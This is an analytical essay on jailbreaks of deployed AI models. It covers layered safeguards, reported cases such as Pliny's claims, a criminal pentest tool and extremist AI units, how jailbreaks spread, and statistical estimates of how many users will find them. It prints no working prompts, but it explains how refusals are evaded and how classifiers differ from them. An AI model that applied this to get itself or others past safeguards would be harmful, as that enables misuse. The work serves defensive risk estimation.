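# How customers find jailbreaks of deployed AI models, and how providers bound the risk

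## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what a paying customer can reach

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the provider wants the model to refuse. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse: training the model to refuse, automatically screening conversations, monitoring, acting against accounts, and limiting who gets access. Jailbreaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, because a few of their skills could do serious damage. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, singled out cybersecurity, biology and chemistry when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The concern is uplift, meaning what a misuser can do with the model's help that they couldn't do with other available tools.

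Much of the work in those fields is legitimate, so refusing every request would block legitimate customers too. A company looking for weaknesses in its own software makes nearly the same request as an intruder looking for a way in. Anthropic, describing Fable 5's cyber safeguards, notes that the difference often lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A prompt is poor evidence of either, so the provider has to allow some requests within a subject and refuse others, and some customers will try to get around the refusals.

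### Hosted and downloadable models

Customers normally use a frontier model as a hosted service, running on computers that the provider or a cloud partner controls. They type into a website or an app, or connect a program through an API (a programming interface). They receive the model's answers but never its weights, the billions of numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it responds.

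Every prompt travels through the provider's systems, where the provider can check it, record it or block it. The provider can also change those systems at any time, for all customers at once. Customers can rephrase a prompt and try again, but they can't inspect the screening. Fable 5 notifies users when a safeguard has diverted their request. This is considerate to honest users, but it also helps attackers a little by showing them which attempts failed.

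Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, with nobody screening the traffic, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses. The developer's later fixes don't reach copies that have already been downloaded. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was still recent, Xander Davies described the work of a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that attacks new models to test them. The team had seen real progress in safeguarding hosted models and "much, much less" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

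People mostly look for jailbreaks in hosted models, because someone who has a model's weights hardly needs one. Downloadable models still help set the baseline for uplift, since jailbreaking a hosted model adds little if a free model already gives the same help.

Providers also sort customers into access tiers, and each tier gets a particular model with a particular set of safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, have the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

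### The layers a request passes

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards appear most often below, describe similar layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published shortly before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers, and then offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. This approach is called defence in depth, in which the provider expects each layer to miss some attacks and relies on the next to catch some of them.

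The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. This training covers every subject the developer thought to include, and the model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse. But refusal isn't guaranteed, and an unusual prompt can fall outside what the training covered. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve.

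Refusal training also cannot establish who is asking. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on safety tests, when it released them in September. The card records that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, so a newer model is not necessarily better at this.

A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks those it classes as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model produced it, which could cut the answer off partway. An output classifier is useful against heavily disguised requests, since a harmful answer may be recognisable however strange the prompt. The input classifier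 catches requests that try to get an answer past the output classifier.

Newer systems also monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. This can help catch disguised requests, which may look innocuous as text but still produce activations typical of their real subject. Anthropic runs a detector called a probe on the activations from all Fable 5.1 traffic. The probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, and the decision to block depends on both results. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

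When a safeguard blocks a query because of concerns about a model's abilities, the customer may still get an answer from a different model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November 2026, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5.

Classifiers cover only the subjects their developers built them for. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, leave out ordinary fraud, game cheating and captcha solving. Other classifiers handle some of the omitted topics, and Anthropic does not consider all of them harmful. Davies reported that the same model could take hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but only minutes for other harmful categories, and attributed the difference to where companies had chosen to invest. This uneven coverage explains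 much of the public confusion about jailbreaks, because a company's report of strong safeguards and a user's screenshot of the same model writing something harmful can both be accurate.

The other blind spot is misuse that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough.

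Reviewing logs later addresses that problem. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, so that its systems could connect events across time and accounts. This review can reveal a new jailbreak, a slow-moving attack, or a criminal using a customer's stolen credentials, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

This layer also needs logs to review, and many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the retention rule hard to accept. Anthropic's remedy, announced in September 2026, lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts while automated monitoring checks them and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use even Fable 5.2 with no retention, which makes this layer much weaker, at best, for their traffic.

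The last layer is action against the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling a user's account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a milder step, training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Measures like these make persistent attempts harder because the person has to keep starting over. But anyone else who knows the jailbreak can keep using it until the provider changes the model or the classifiers.

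### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. The scheme depends on a "safety margin", the company's term for a band of probably harmless requests that a provider deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Suppose a newspaper offers its readers an AI model that must never reveal the solutions to the prize crossword. To be safe, the provider also blocks most questions about how crossword clues work, though these are harmless.

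- A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin. A reader finds a wording that makes the model explain what an anagram clue is, and the prize is no less secure than before.
- A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. The reader's wording yields the solutions to anagram clues in the prize puzzle and fails on every other kind.
- A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. With one form of words, the reader can get the solution to almost any clue, this week and next.

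Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some harmful narrow ones. It considers the narrow ones typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. Serious misuse tends to take many steps. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as something like a recipe, which a person can reuse throughout a process that needs many exchanges with the model. Someone with only a narrow jailbreak would have to find another one whenever the next step fell outside its scope.

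There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) requires an attack to get answers to all eight of a fixed set of harmful queries, in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. No attack met this threshold in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break the safeguards in order to measure and improve them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses the term more loosely, for a method that "can very broadly bypass" the safeguards and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, without specifying a number. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold they used, and it doesn't show how many lesser jailbreaks they found.

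### Getting past a refusal and getting past a classifier

The difference between a model's own refusals and the classifiers was central to a dispute in the week Fable 5 launched. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it had declined in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

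A refusal comes from the same model that would otherwise write the answer, so a prompt that changes how the model continues the conversation acts directly on the refusal. A classifier is trained separately and only to detect harmful exchanges, so getting the main model to comply does not change the classifier's result. The attacker needs a prompt that makes the model comply and also avoids detection by the classifier. These aims conflict because the more openly useful an answer is to the attacker, the easier it is to recognise as harmful.

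Still, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and SecurityWeek did not test the claim independently. The dispute is also partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic used the word only for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under the broader definition used here, persuading a model to drop a refusal is also a jailbreak if the model then gives help it should have withheld, though Anthropic judged the result shown in the screenshots to be trivial.

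On many subjects, the model's refusal is the main barrier. At launch, the new Fable 5 classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). They did not cover psychological manipulation, one of the topics on Pliny's list. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers can be bypassed too.

### Why full resistance is out of reach

Anthropic has consistently avoided claiming that its safeguards are jailbreak-proof. On 12 June 2026, the day it suspended Fable 5 because of a US government order, the company wrote that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. On 30 June it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. In its September system card, it judged that jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult,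 though not impossible".

People whose job is to attack the models agree with providers that safeguards can't stop every jailbreak, though providers also have an interest in saying so, because nobody can then treat each new jailbreak as a broken promise. Davies said that the team had broken every model it had tried to test, and that defenders were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, who improve their methods whenever the defences improve. That record predates Fable 5, but the same institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of that model in a brief testing window before launch, even though an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced none.

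This is a track record rather than a proof, but there are reasons to expect it to continue. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and developers can train only against attacks they have seen or generated. They also cannot keep tightening the safeguards without blocking more of the legitimate work that customers pay for.

If some jailbreaks will always get through, a provider can still influence how many people find, how much each one unlocks, and how long it keeps working. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough to produce that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A narrow jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to find and stops working the next day may do no harm. Providers worry more about a universal one that circulates unnoticed for a month.

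## Who finds jailbreaks, and how they spread

Most people who use an AI model never try to get past its safeguards. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of how few do. To collect harmless prompts, the team took WildChat, a record of what people typed into a public chatbot in 2023, ran the prompts through an open model and read the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer. Among those they found 54 jailbreaks, compared with 19,650 prompts that they kept as harmless, or about one in 365. The real share was probably higher, because the method misses any jailbreak that failed on that model. But many of the 54 senders had presumably copied their prompt from somebody else rather than finding it themselves.

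The people who find jailbreaks are a small group. They differ in skill and, more importantly for the provider, in what they do with a jailbreak after finding it.

### Accidental finders

In August 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper was at MATS, an AI safety research programme, building systems to catch AI agents that misbehave. Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt to generate test material for this work. On 9 September Barton-Cooper wondered whether someone could misuse the prompt, pasted it into an ordinary chat window and made minor changes. Two or three hours later it was a reliable universal jailbreak for one model. "Universal" here meant that the prompt drew detailed harmful answers across weapons and cyber topics, with no numerical threshold. After about three days of checking, Barton-Cooper had confirmed that the prompt worked unchanged on three of the four frontier models of the time. In later tests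 on 23 models, it failed completely on Anthropic's newer ones but still worked on several other companies' models.

Barton-Cooper had the training to recognize what the prompt could do, and investigated further. A customer who gets an unexpectedly frank answer in the middle of other work may not notice it or may ignore it, so providers probably hear about few accidental finds. These finds are also hard to account for in estimates based on time spent attacking a model. Most of the work on the prompt had nothing to do with breaking safeguards, so only the last few hours would have counted.

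Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker from the Fable 5 dispute, independently came up with a similar idea and later published a jailbreak based on it. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret can't assume that nobody else will find it.

### People who publish

Public claims of jailbreaks are hard to settle, as the argument over Pliny's Fable 5 post showed. Outsiders can verify little from screenshots, and publishing the full prompts and answers would make them available to everyone. Anthropic had the usage records, and it told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent traffic had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. That is better evidence than screenshots, but the model had been public for only a few days, and reviewers can only find what they know how to recognise.

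In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) suggest that some people publish jailbreaks for attention or to retaliate against a company, and others to force a quick fix. Many hobbyists have tamer aims. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier project had collected in 2023 from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites and labelled as jailbreaks. They first excluded 1,036, mostly long role-playing stories written to get explicit material out of a model. Only about a third of the 2,674 were universal jailbreaks, meaning that a user could attach any harmful request to them. The rest were narrow or weren't jailbreaks at all.

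### People who report

Some people who find jailbreaks report them to the provider or to a government. The most consequential report so far came from Amazon researchers, whose findings on Fable 5, according to Anthropic, preceded the US order of 12 June 2026.

Independent researchers have had less attention. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about the September jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots and redacted evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, another researcher, working with colleagues from the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, described seven jailbreaks in July 2026, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of them again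 with identical prompts, and says it still worked and that Anthropic did not answer emails about it. This is only the researcher's account, but if it is right, a jailbreak can still work months after its finder has done everything a provider would want.

The same person may report one jailbreak and publish the next. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that confidentiality terms push some researchers towards posting jailbreaks on X instead of reporting them, and that someone with no well-paid, legitimate outlet for a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it.

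### Misusers

Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, draws on research by the security company Cato Networks to describe a Russian-speaking criminal, using the name Trim, who built a commercial product on jailbroken Claude. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. By 21 June, Trim was offering the same readers a paid tool that scans a website for weaknesses and writes a report, using jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 for part of the work. Trim claimed to have paid a reseller on Telegram $4 for access to Claude, and offered free keys to the first 50 testers.

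The tool's jailbroken model was Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Fable 5. The tool also ran 14 conventional scanning programs, so it's hard to tell how much the model added. But a buyer of such a tool doesn't need to know what a jailbreak is, because the seller supplies the jailbreak and has a commercial reason to find a replacement when it stops working.

Trim said that part of the product's instructions came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden text a provider puts at the start of every conversation. Earlier that month, Pliny had published what was supposedly the same prompt. Mascellino does not trace the leak to Pliny, but people who want to misuse a model can use whatever a hobbyist posts.

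Other misusers keep their methods within a group. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both of the movement's factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models for help with explosives, captured weapons and attack planning. When a model refused, trained users worked around the refusal, asked outside trainers for help or switched to another account.

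These are recollections, and Juelich did not try to measure how much the models improved the group's abilities or test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Some requests were for general information that a provider might well allow. In Juelich's words, quoted by ADF Magazine, users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards". The interviews are better evidence of how the group was organised. They describe people who mostly learned jailbreaks from someone else and had a system for passing them on.

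### How one finder supplies many users

A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so copying it is free and takes no skill. The best public record of that copying comes from JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024. People uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and logged-in visitors voted each one up or down based on whether it worked. The most popular prompts appeared at the top of the page.

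Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site from between February and December 2023. They kept 76 universal jailbreaks, each a single prompt with a gap for the user's own request, and used the votes to simulate which ones people might have used on a given day. Their simulation has two kinds of user. Novices choose among whatever is well known, and experienced users follow what is currently gaining attention:

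P(novice picks jailbreak i) = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₘ)

P(experienced user picks jailbreak i) = gᵢ / (g₁ + … + gₘ)

Here m is the number of jailbreaks on the site that day, v is a jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and g is the rate at which its net votes are rising. Negative values of v and g count as zero. Suppose the site lists three jailbreaks with 500, 300 and 200 net votes, gaining 0, 5 and 15 net votes a day. A novice picks the first jailbreak 50% of the time. An experienced user never picks it and picks the third 75% of the time.

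Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day in this way, with each draw equally likely to come from each kind of user. Over the ten months, a series of prompts each dominated the daily sample until a newer one replaced it. The new prompts were usually similar enough to the old ones that a detector could keep up by retraining on its own results.

Votes don't measure how often a prompt was used, since a visitor might vote once and use the prompt a hundred times, or vote for it out of amusement. The simulation also leaves out the period when only a few people know a jailbreak, which a provider would most like to understand. Piet and colleagues dated each jailbreak from the day it received the most net votes and discarded everything earlier, which makes sense for testing a detector. Still, anyone could visit a site that offered 76 jailbreak prompts, so a user in 2023 had little reason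 to find one personally.

### What has changed since 2023

Public jailbreaks now seem scarcer and seem to stop working sooner. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how people on cybercrime forums talk about AI, using 3,202 threads from a database of more than 100 million posts. Early success with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Forum members found working methods increasingly hard to come by, and these usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing jailbreaks for downloadable models, which no provider can patch but which were slower and much less capable.

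Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are making large-scale misuse by beginners harder, which they call an unexpected finding for a paper critical of the industry. People with a good jailbreak have a strong reason to keep it off the forums, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the more effective users may stay quiet. But they argue that anyone with a real advantage could also gain money and prestige by advertising it, so more evidence should have surfaced. The forum threads they studied end in December 2025, when they could find no serious criminal tool for sale with a language model built into it. Trim's product appeared six months later. It is unclear whether it counts as serious, because the description of what it can do comes from Trim's own advertising.

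Forum sellers had already been offering packaged jailbreaks as "dark" chatbots since 2023. When the apparent developers of one well-known example left the market, they admitted that anyone could match it by using a familiar jailbreak on ChatGPT.

Jailbreak methods also spread through channels that outsiders cannot measure. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State has offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, AFP quotes one of Juelich's interviewees, who recalled foreign trainers gathering senior members in a room and demonstrating on a projector. About 30 to 50 people attended one such session, according to HSToday. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the models and passed their questions up to the AI unit, so one trained operator could serve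 many people. Looser networks also trade methods. DW cites two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, who saw extremists on messaging channels sharing prompts and links to conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

A published jailbreak reaches the most people, but publication also shows the provider what to fix. A private group has fewer users but may keep its method for longer. In a hypothetical example, 5,000 people using a published jailbreak for four days get 20,000 person-days of access, while 40 people using a private one for a year get 14,600. The totals are similar, but the 40 private users are more likely to have a serious purpose and the time to pursue it. No public data show how long private jailbreaks last.

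### Old jailbreaks on new models

When a provider releases a new model, people try the jailbreaks they already have. 0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue against each new release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives 0DIN's results for three successive Claude models: 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

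The last step, a fall of 88%, fits with Anthropic having added much stronger classifiers to Fable 5. It's also a result that 0DIN had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the company markets a scanner for testing models against known jailbreaks and benefits when plenty of them work. It does have an interest in the other half of Hall's message, that 11 is only a minimum. That part is fair as far as it goes, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. (Hall blames the suspension on Pliny's post, which doesn't match Anthropic's account of the Amazon report.)

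Hall doesn't define a working jailbreak, so it is unclear what the 11 that worked on Fable 5 did. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue. A prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, on a subject the classifiers don't cover, might count the same as one that gets real help with a cyberattack. Pliny and Anthropic disagreed on this very point. Fable 5 also passes some blocked requests to Opus 4.8, on which 91 of the jailbreaks worked. Unless the testers checked which model produced each answer, some of the 11 could be successes against Opus 4.8.

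The comparison also favours newer models, because researchers found the catalogue's jailbreaks on earlier systems and Anthropic has had time to train against any that became public or were reported. A low count therefore means an attacker can't simply reuse old jailbreaks, which hinders people who copy them much more than people who can devise new ones.

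## How the expected number of jailbreaks grows with access

Reusing an old jailbreak takes minutes, but devising a new one takes longer, and a model's many customers can together spend a lot of time trying. A first estimate of how many new jailbreaks they will find is rH, the product of the find rate and the probing hours. *Probing hours*, H, are the total time users spend trying to get past the safeguards. The *find rate*, r, is the average number of new jailbreaks of a stated kind found per probing hour. If users find one jailbreak per 5,000 hours on average (r = 0.0002) and probe for 20,000 hours, the expected number is 4.

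Narrow jailbreaks are much easier to find than universal ones, so each kind needs its own r, and a low r for one doesn't imply a low r for the other.

The actual number will vary around the expected one. If finds happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. To get the chance of no finds at all, cut the H hours into n short slices. The chance of a find in each slice is rH/n, so the chance that every slice passes without one is (1 − rH/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rH). Therefore:

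P(at least one find) = 1 − exp(−rH)

| Expected finds, rH | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 150 | practically 100% |

For very small numbers, the two columns nearly agree. Once a few finds are expected, the chance of at least one is close to 100% and barely changes. A provider that cut the expected number from 150 to 10 would remove most of its problem, but the chance would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Unlike chances, expected numbers also add up across months and groups of customers. Since providers already concede that somebody will get through eventually, it is more useful to estimate how many people will.

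### What a clean test shows

Before a release, a provider can pay testers to look for jailbreaks. Suppose they spend T hours and find none of the stated kind. If the true find rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is exp(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which testers would come up empty only 5% of the time:

exp(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no one in a drug trial has a particular side effect.

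Suppose testers find no jailbreak in 1,000 hours, about the length of the bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The 95% upper limit on the rate of finding jailbreaks, r, is then 3/1,000, or 0.003 an hour. At that rate, users who probe for 50,000 hours would find an expected 0.003 × 50,000 = 150 jailbreaks. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number is below one, the provider would need to show that r is below 1/50,000. This takes about 150,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, or 75 people working full time for a year. In general, a provider would have to test for three times as long as all its users will ever probe to show that they can expect to find fewer than one jailbreak.

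The 150 is an upper limit, not a forecast. Very different find rates are compatible with the same clean test:

| True finds per hour | Chance that 1,000 hours are clean | Expected finds in 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5% | 150 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 0.5 |

A test that finds no jailbreaks makes the top row implausible but barely helps distinguish between the other rows. Drug safety has the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators recommend the rule of three for estimating the frequency of side effects that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

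*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to jailbreaks. The team, at FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques and tried them on four companies' flagship models in July. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, then by the rule of three up to 0.3% of all such combinations could still be universal. The team put the number of possible combinations above 100 million, so as many as 300,000 could be universal.

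A test can also report no jailbreaks because it failed to recognize one that a tester found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. FAR.AI used an automated grader, which missed 58 of the 246 answers that human reviewers judged harmful, or 24%. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

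### Differences in skill

Measuring access in probing hours gives a curious teenager's hour the same weight as a professional red-teamer's. The expected number of finds is still correct if r is the right average over everybody's hours, but differences between attackers make the outcome less predictable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an exceptional attacker takes an interest in the model and makes 30 finds, and that nobody else would make any. The expected number is 3, for which the Poisson formula gives a 95% chance of at least one find. The actual chance is 10%, but the result would be much worse, with 30 finds.

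Security research has a similar imbalance. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report software flaws. Within a programme, the share of researchers who found more than x flaws fell roughly as x^(−1.63), so for every 43 researchers who found more than some large number of flaws, about one found more than ten times that number. A provider that hires a dozen testers will probably miss the few people who would find the most, and will then underestimate how many jailbreaks customers will find.

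The number of people still matters a lot. In the same programmes, total finds grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so having ten times as many researchers was associated with about 12.6 times as many finds. This is close to the linear growth implied by rH. Some of the association may exist because programmes with more flaws attract more researchers.

Testers are usually more skilled than customers, which lowers the estimate. If an average customer's hour produces a tenth as many finds as a tester's, the limit of 150 becomes 15. FAR.AI's results suggest that a difference of this size is realistic. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations chosen by experts were universal, compared with 6.3% of those chosen at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. These results measure success per combination tried, not per hour, and random choice is a weak baseline. On Fable 5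 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the experts' 500 combinations also failed.

But customers may look for jailbreaks where testers don't. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam et al., 2023) compares flaws that outsiders and staff reported in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The two groups found significantly different types of flaw in different parts of both browsers. If jailbreaks are similar, a large customer base will try approaches that no tester thought of, and a discount for customers' lower skill could make the estimate too low.

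### Repeated finds

The product rH treats every find as a new jailbreak. In practice people hit on the same idea independently, as Barton-Cooper and Pliny did. Suppose a model has 20 jailbreaks that people could find, and each turns up once per 10,000 probing hours on average. In 50,000 hours users will make about 100 finds, but the expected number of different jailbreaks is only 20 × (1 − exp(−5)), or 19.9. If the i-th jailbreak has its own find rate λᵢ, then:

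expected number of different jailbreaks = Σ (1 − exp(−λᵢH))

The expected number of different jailbreaks grows in proportion to H at first and then flattens out, staying below rH because some finds are duplicates. Duplicates don't reduce the number of people who have found a jailbreak, which in this example is still up to 100. A provider can plan its patching around the 20 different jailbreaks, but the number of finders may matter more if it is worried about misuse, because each finder decides separately what to do.

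Atefi and colleagues found that 15% of 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium were duplicates, as were 21% of 6,066 on Firefox. These shares would presumably be higher if no flaws were fixed, since nobody can rediscover a flaw that no longer exists. FAR.AI corrects for near-duplicates by checking how many techniques two jailbreaks share, so ten minor variations of one idea count as little more than one jailbreak.

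Repeats are also useful evidence about what remains. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a biologist's survey of species, in which the question is how likely the next animal is to belong to a species nobody has recorded. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma codes, answers this from the species seen exactly once:

chance that the next find is new ≈ (jailbreaks found exactly once) / (all finds)

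If testers make 30 finds, and 6 of those are jailbreaks that came up only once, about 20% of further finds should be new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the idea to tests that expose no errors. The first error would be something new, so the chance of seeing it on the next test can't be higher than the chance of seeing anything new. Red teams could in principle do the same by recording every kind of partial success. However, the method assumes that each attempt is a random draw, but human testers learn from their failures.

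### Running out of easy jailbreaks

If the provider fixes the jailbreaks people find, the easy ones are found first and the discovery rate falls. Maillart and colleagues found that most discoveries came within weeks of a bounty programme's launch. After that, the discovery rate fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so a tenfold increase in t cut the rate to about 40% of its earlier value. Part of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes. The study had no data on the hours researchers spent searching, so it can't show how much harder the remaining flaws were to find.

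Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explain this decline more generally in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. Let Eᵢ be the chance that a random test triggers bug i. The bug then survives t tests with probability exp(−Eᵢt), so the chance that any single bug remains falls exponentially with testing. Yet in large systems such as IBM's mainframe operating systems, the failure rate fell only as k/t, where k is a constant.

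This happens because some bugs show up far more often than others. After 10,000 tests, a bug that shows up in one test in 100 is almost certainly gone, and a bug that shows up in one test in a billion hardly ever causes trouble. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in 10,000 tests. After 100,000 tests, those are mostly gone too, and most failures come from bugs ten times rarer. Doubling the testing therefore only halves the failure rate. Brady and colleagues note that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

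If jailbreaks followed the same law, the expected number would be much lower than rH. Start from the limit of 0.003 finds an hour after 1,000 hours of testing, which makes k equal to 3. Over the next 50,000 hours the expected number is the area under k/t from 1,000 to 51,000 hours:

3 × ln(51,000 / 1,000) ≈ 12

That is 12 finds instead of 150. From then on, each doubling of the total hours would bring only about two more.

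I would not lean on the 12, though, because the law assumes that people report each bug and that a fix removes it.

A jailbreak that its finder keeps secret remains unpatched, and a patch may stop one wording while close variants still work. Brady and colleagues also warn that testing removes bugs only from the parts of the software it covers. In their experience, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and then a new tester quickly finds several important bugs in the same software.

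### New models and automated probing

Clean hours apply only to the system that the testers attacked. Each update can remove old jailbreaks and introduce new ones, so updates tend to raise the estimate over a year or more. If a provider spreads 1,000 clean hours evenly over four releases and can't assume that the releases are equally resistant, it has only 250 clean hours for each. Its upper limit for any one release is then 0.012 finds an hour, four times the limit it would get from 1,000 clean hours on a single release.

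Newer models aren't reliably safer either. When xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the ten universal biology jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues had found with expert guidance stopped working. In the other four domains, they found about as many jailbreaks as before or more, and random search found more overall. Research on browsers also suggests that new releases deserve extra attention. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in development versions than in stable ones, where many of the easy ones have already been removed.

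AI tools also raise the estimate, because they let people make many more attempts per hour of their own time. Somebody who spends a few minutes setting up 50 automated sessions and leaves them running overnight makes thousands of attempts, and a count of human hours would miss nearly all of them.

However, discoveries grow more slowly than attempts. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) examined a technique that feeds a program machine-generated inputs until it fails. Using data from almost 300 programs, they found that twice as many machines could find the same known bugs in half the time, but that each additional new bug might require doubling the machines again. In one of their illustrations, a company fixes five critical bugs that it found with 2.5 million machines, and an attacker with 250 million machines then finds at most five more. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the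 clock on real runs and didn't account for the overhead of coordinating them. A k/t decline would produce this pattern. By analogy, cheap automation should help many more people rediscover easy jailbreaks but do less to uncover hard ones.

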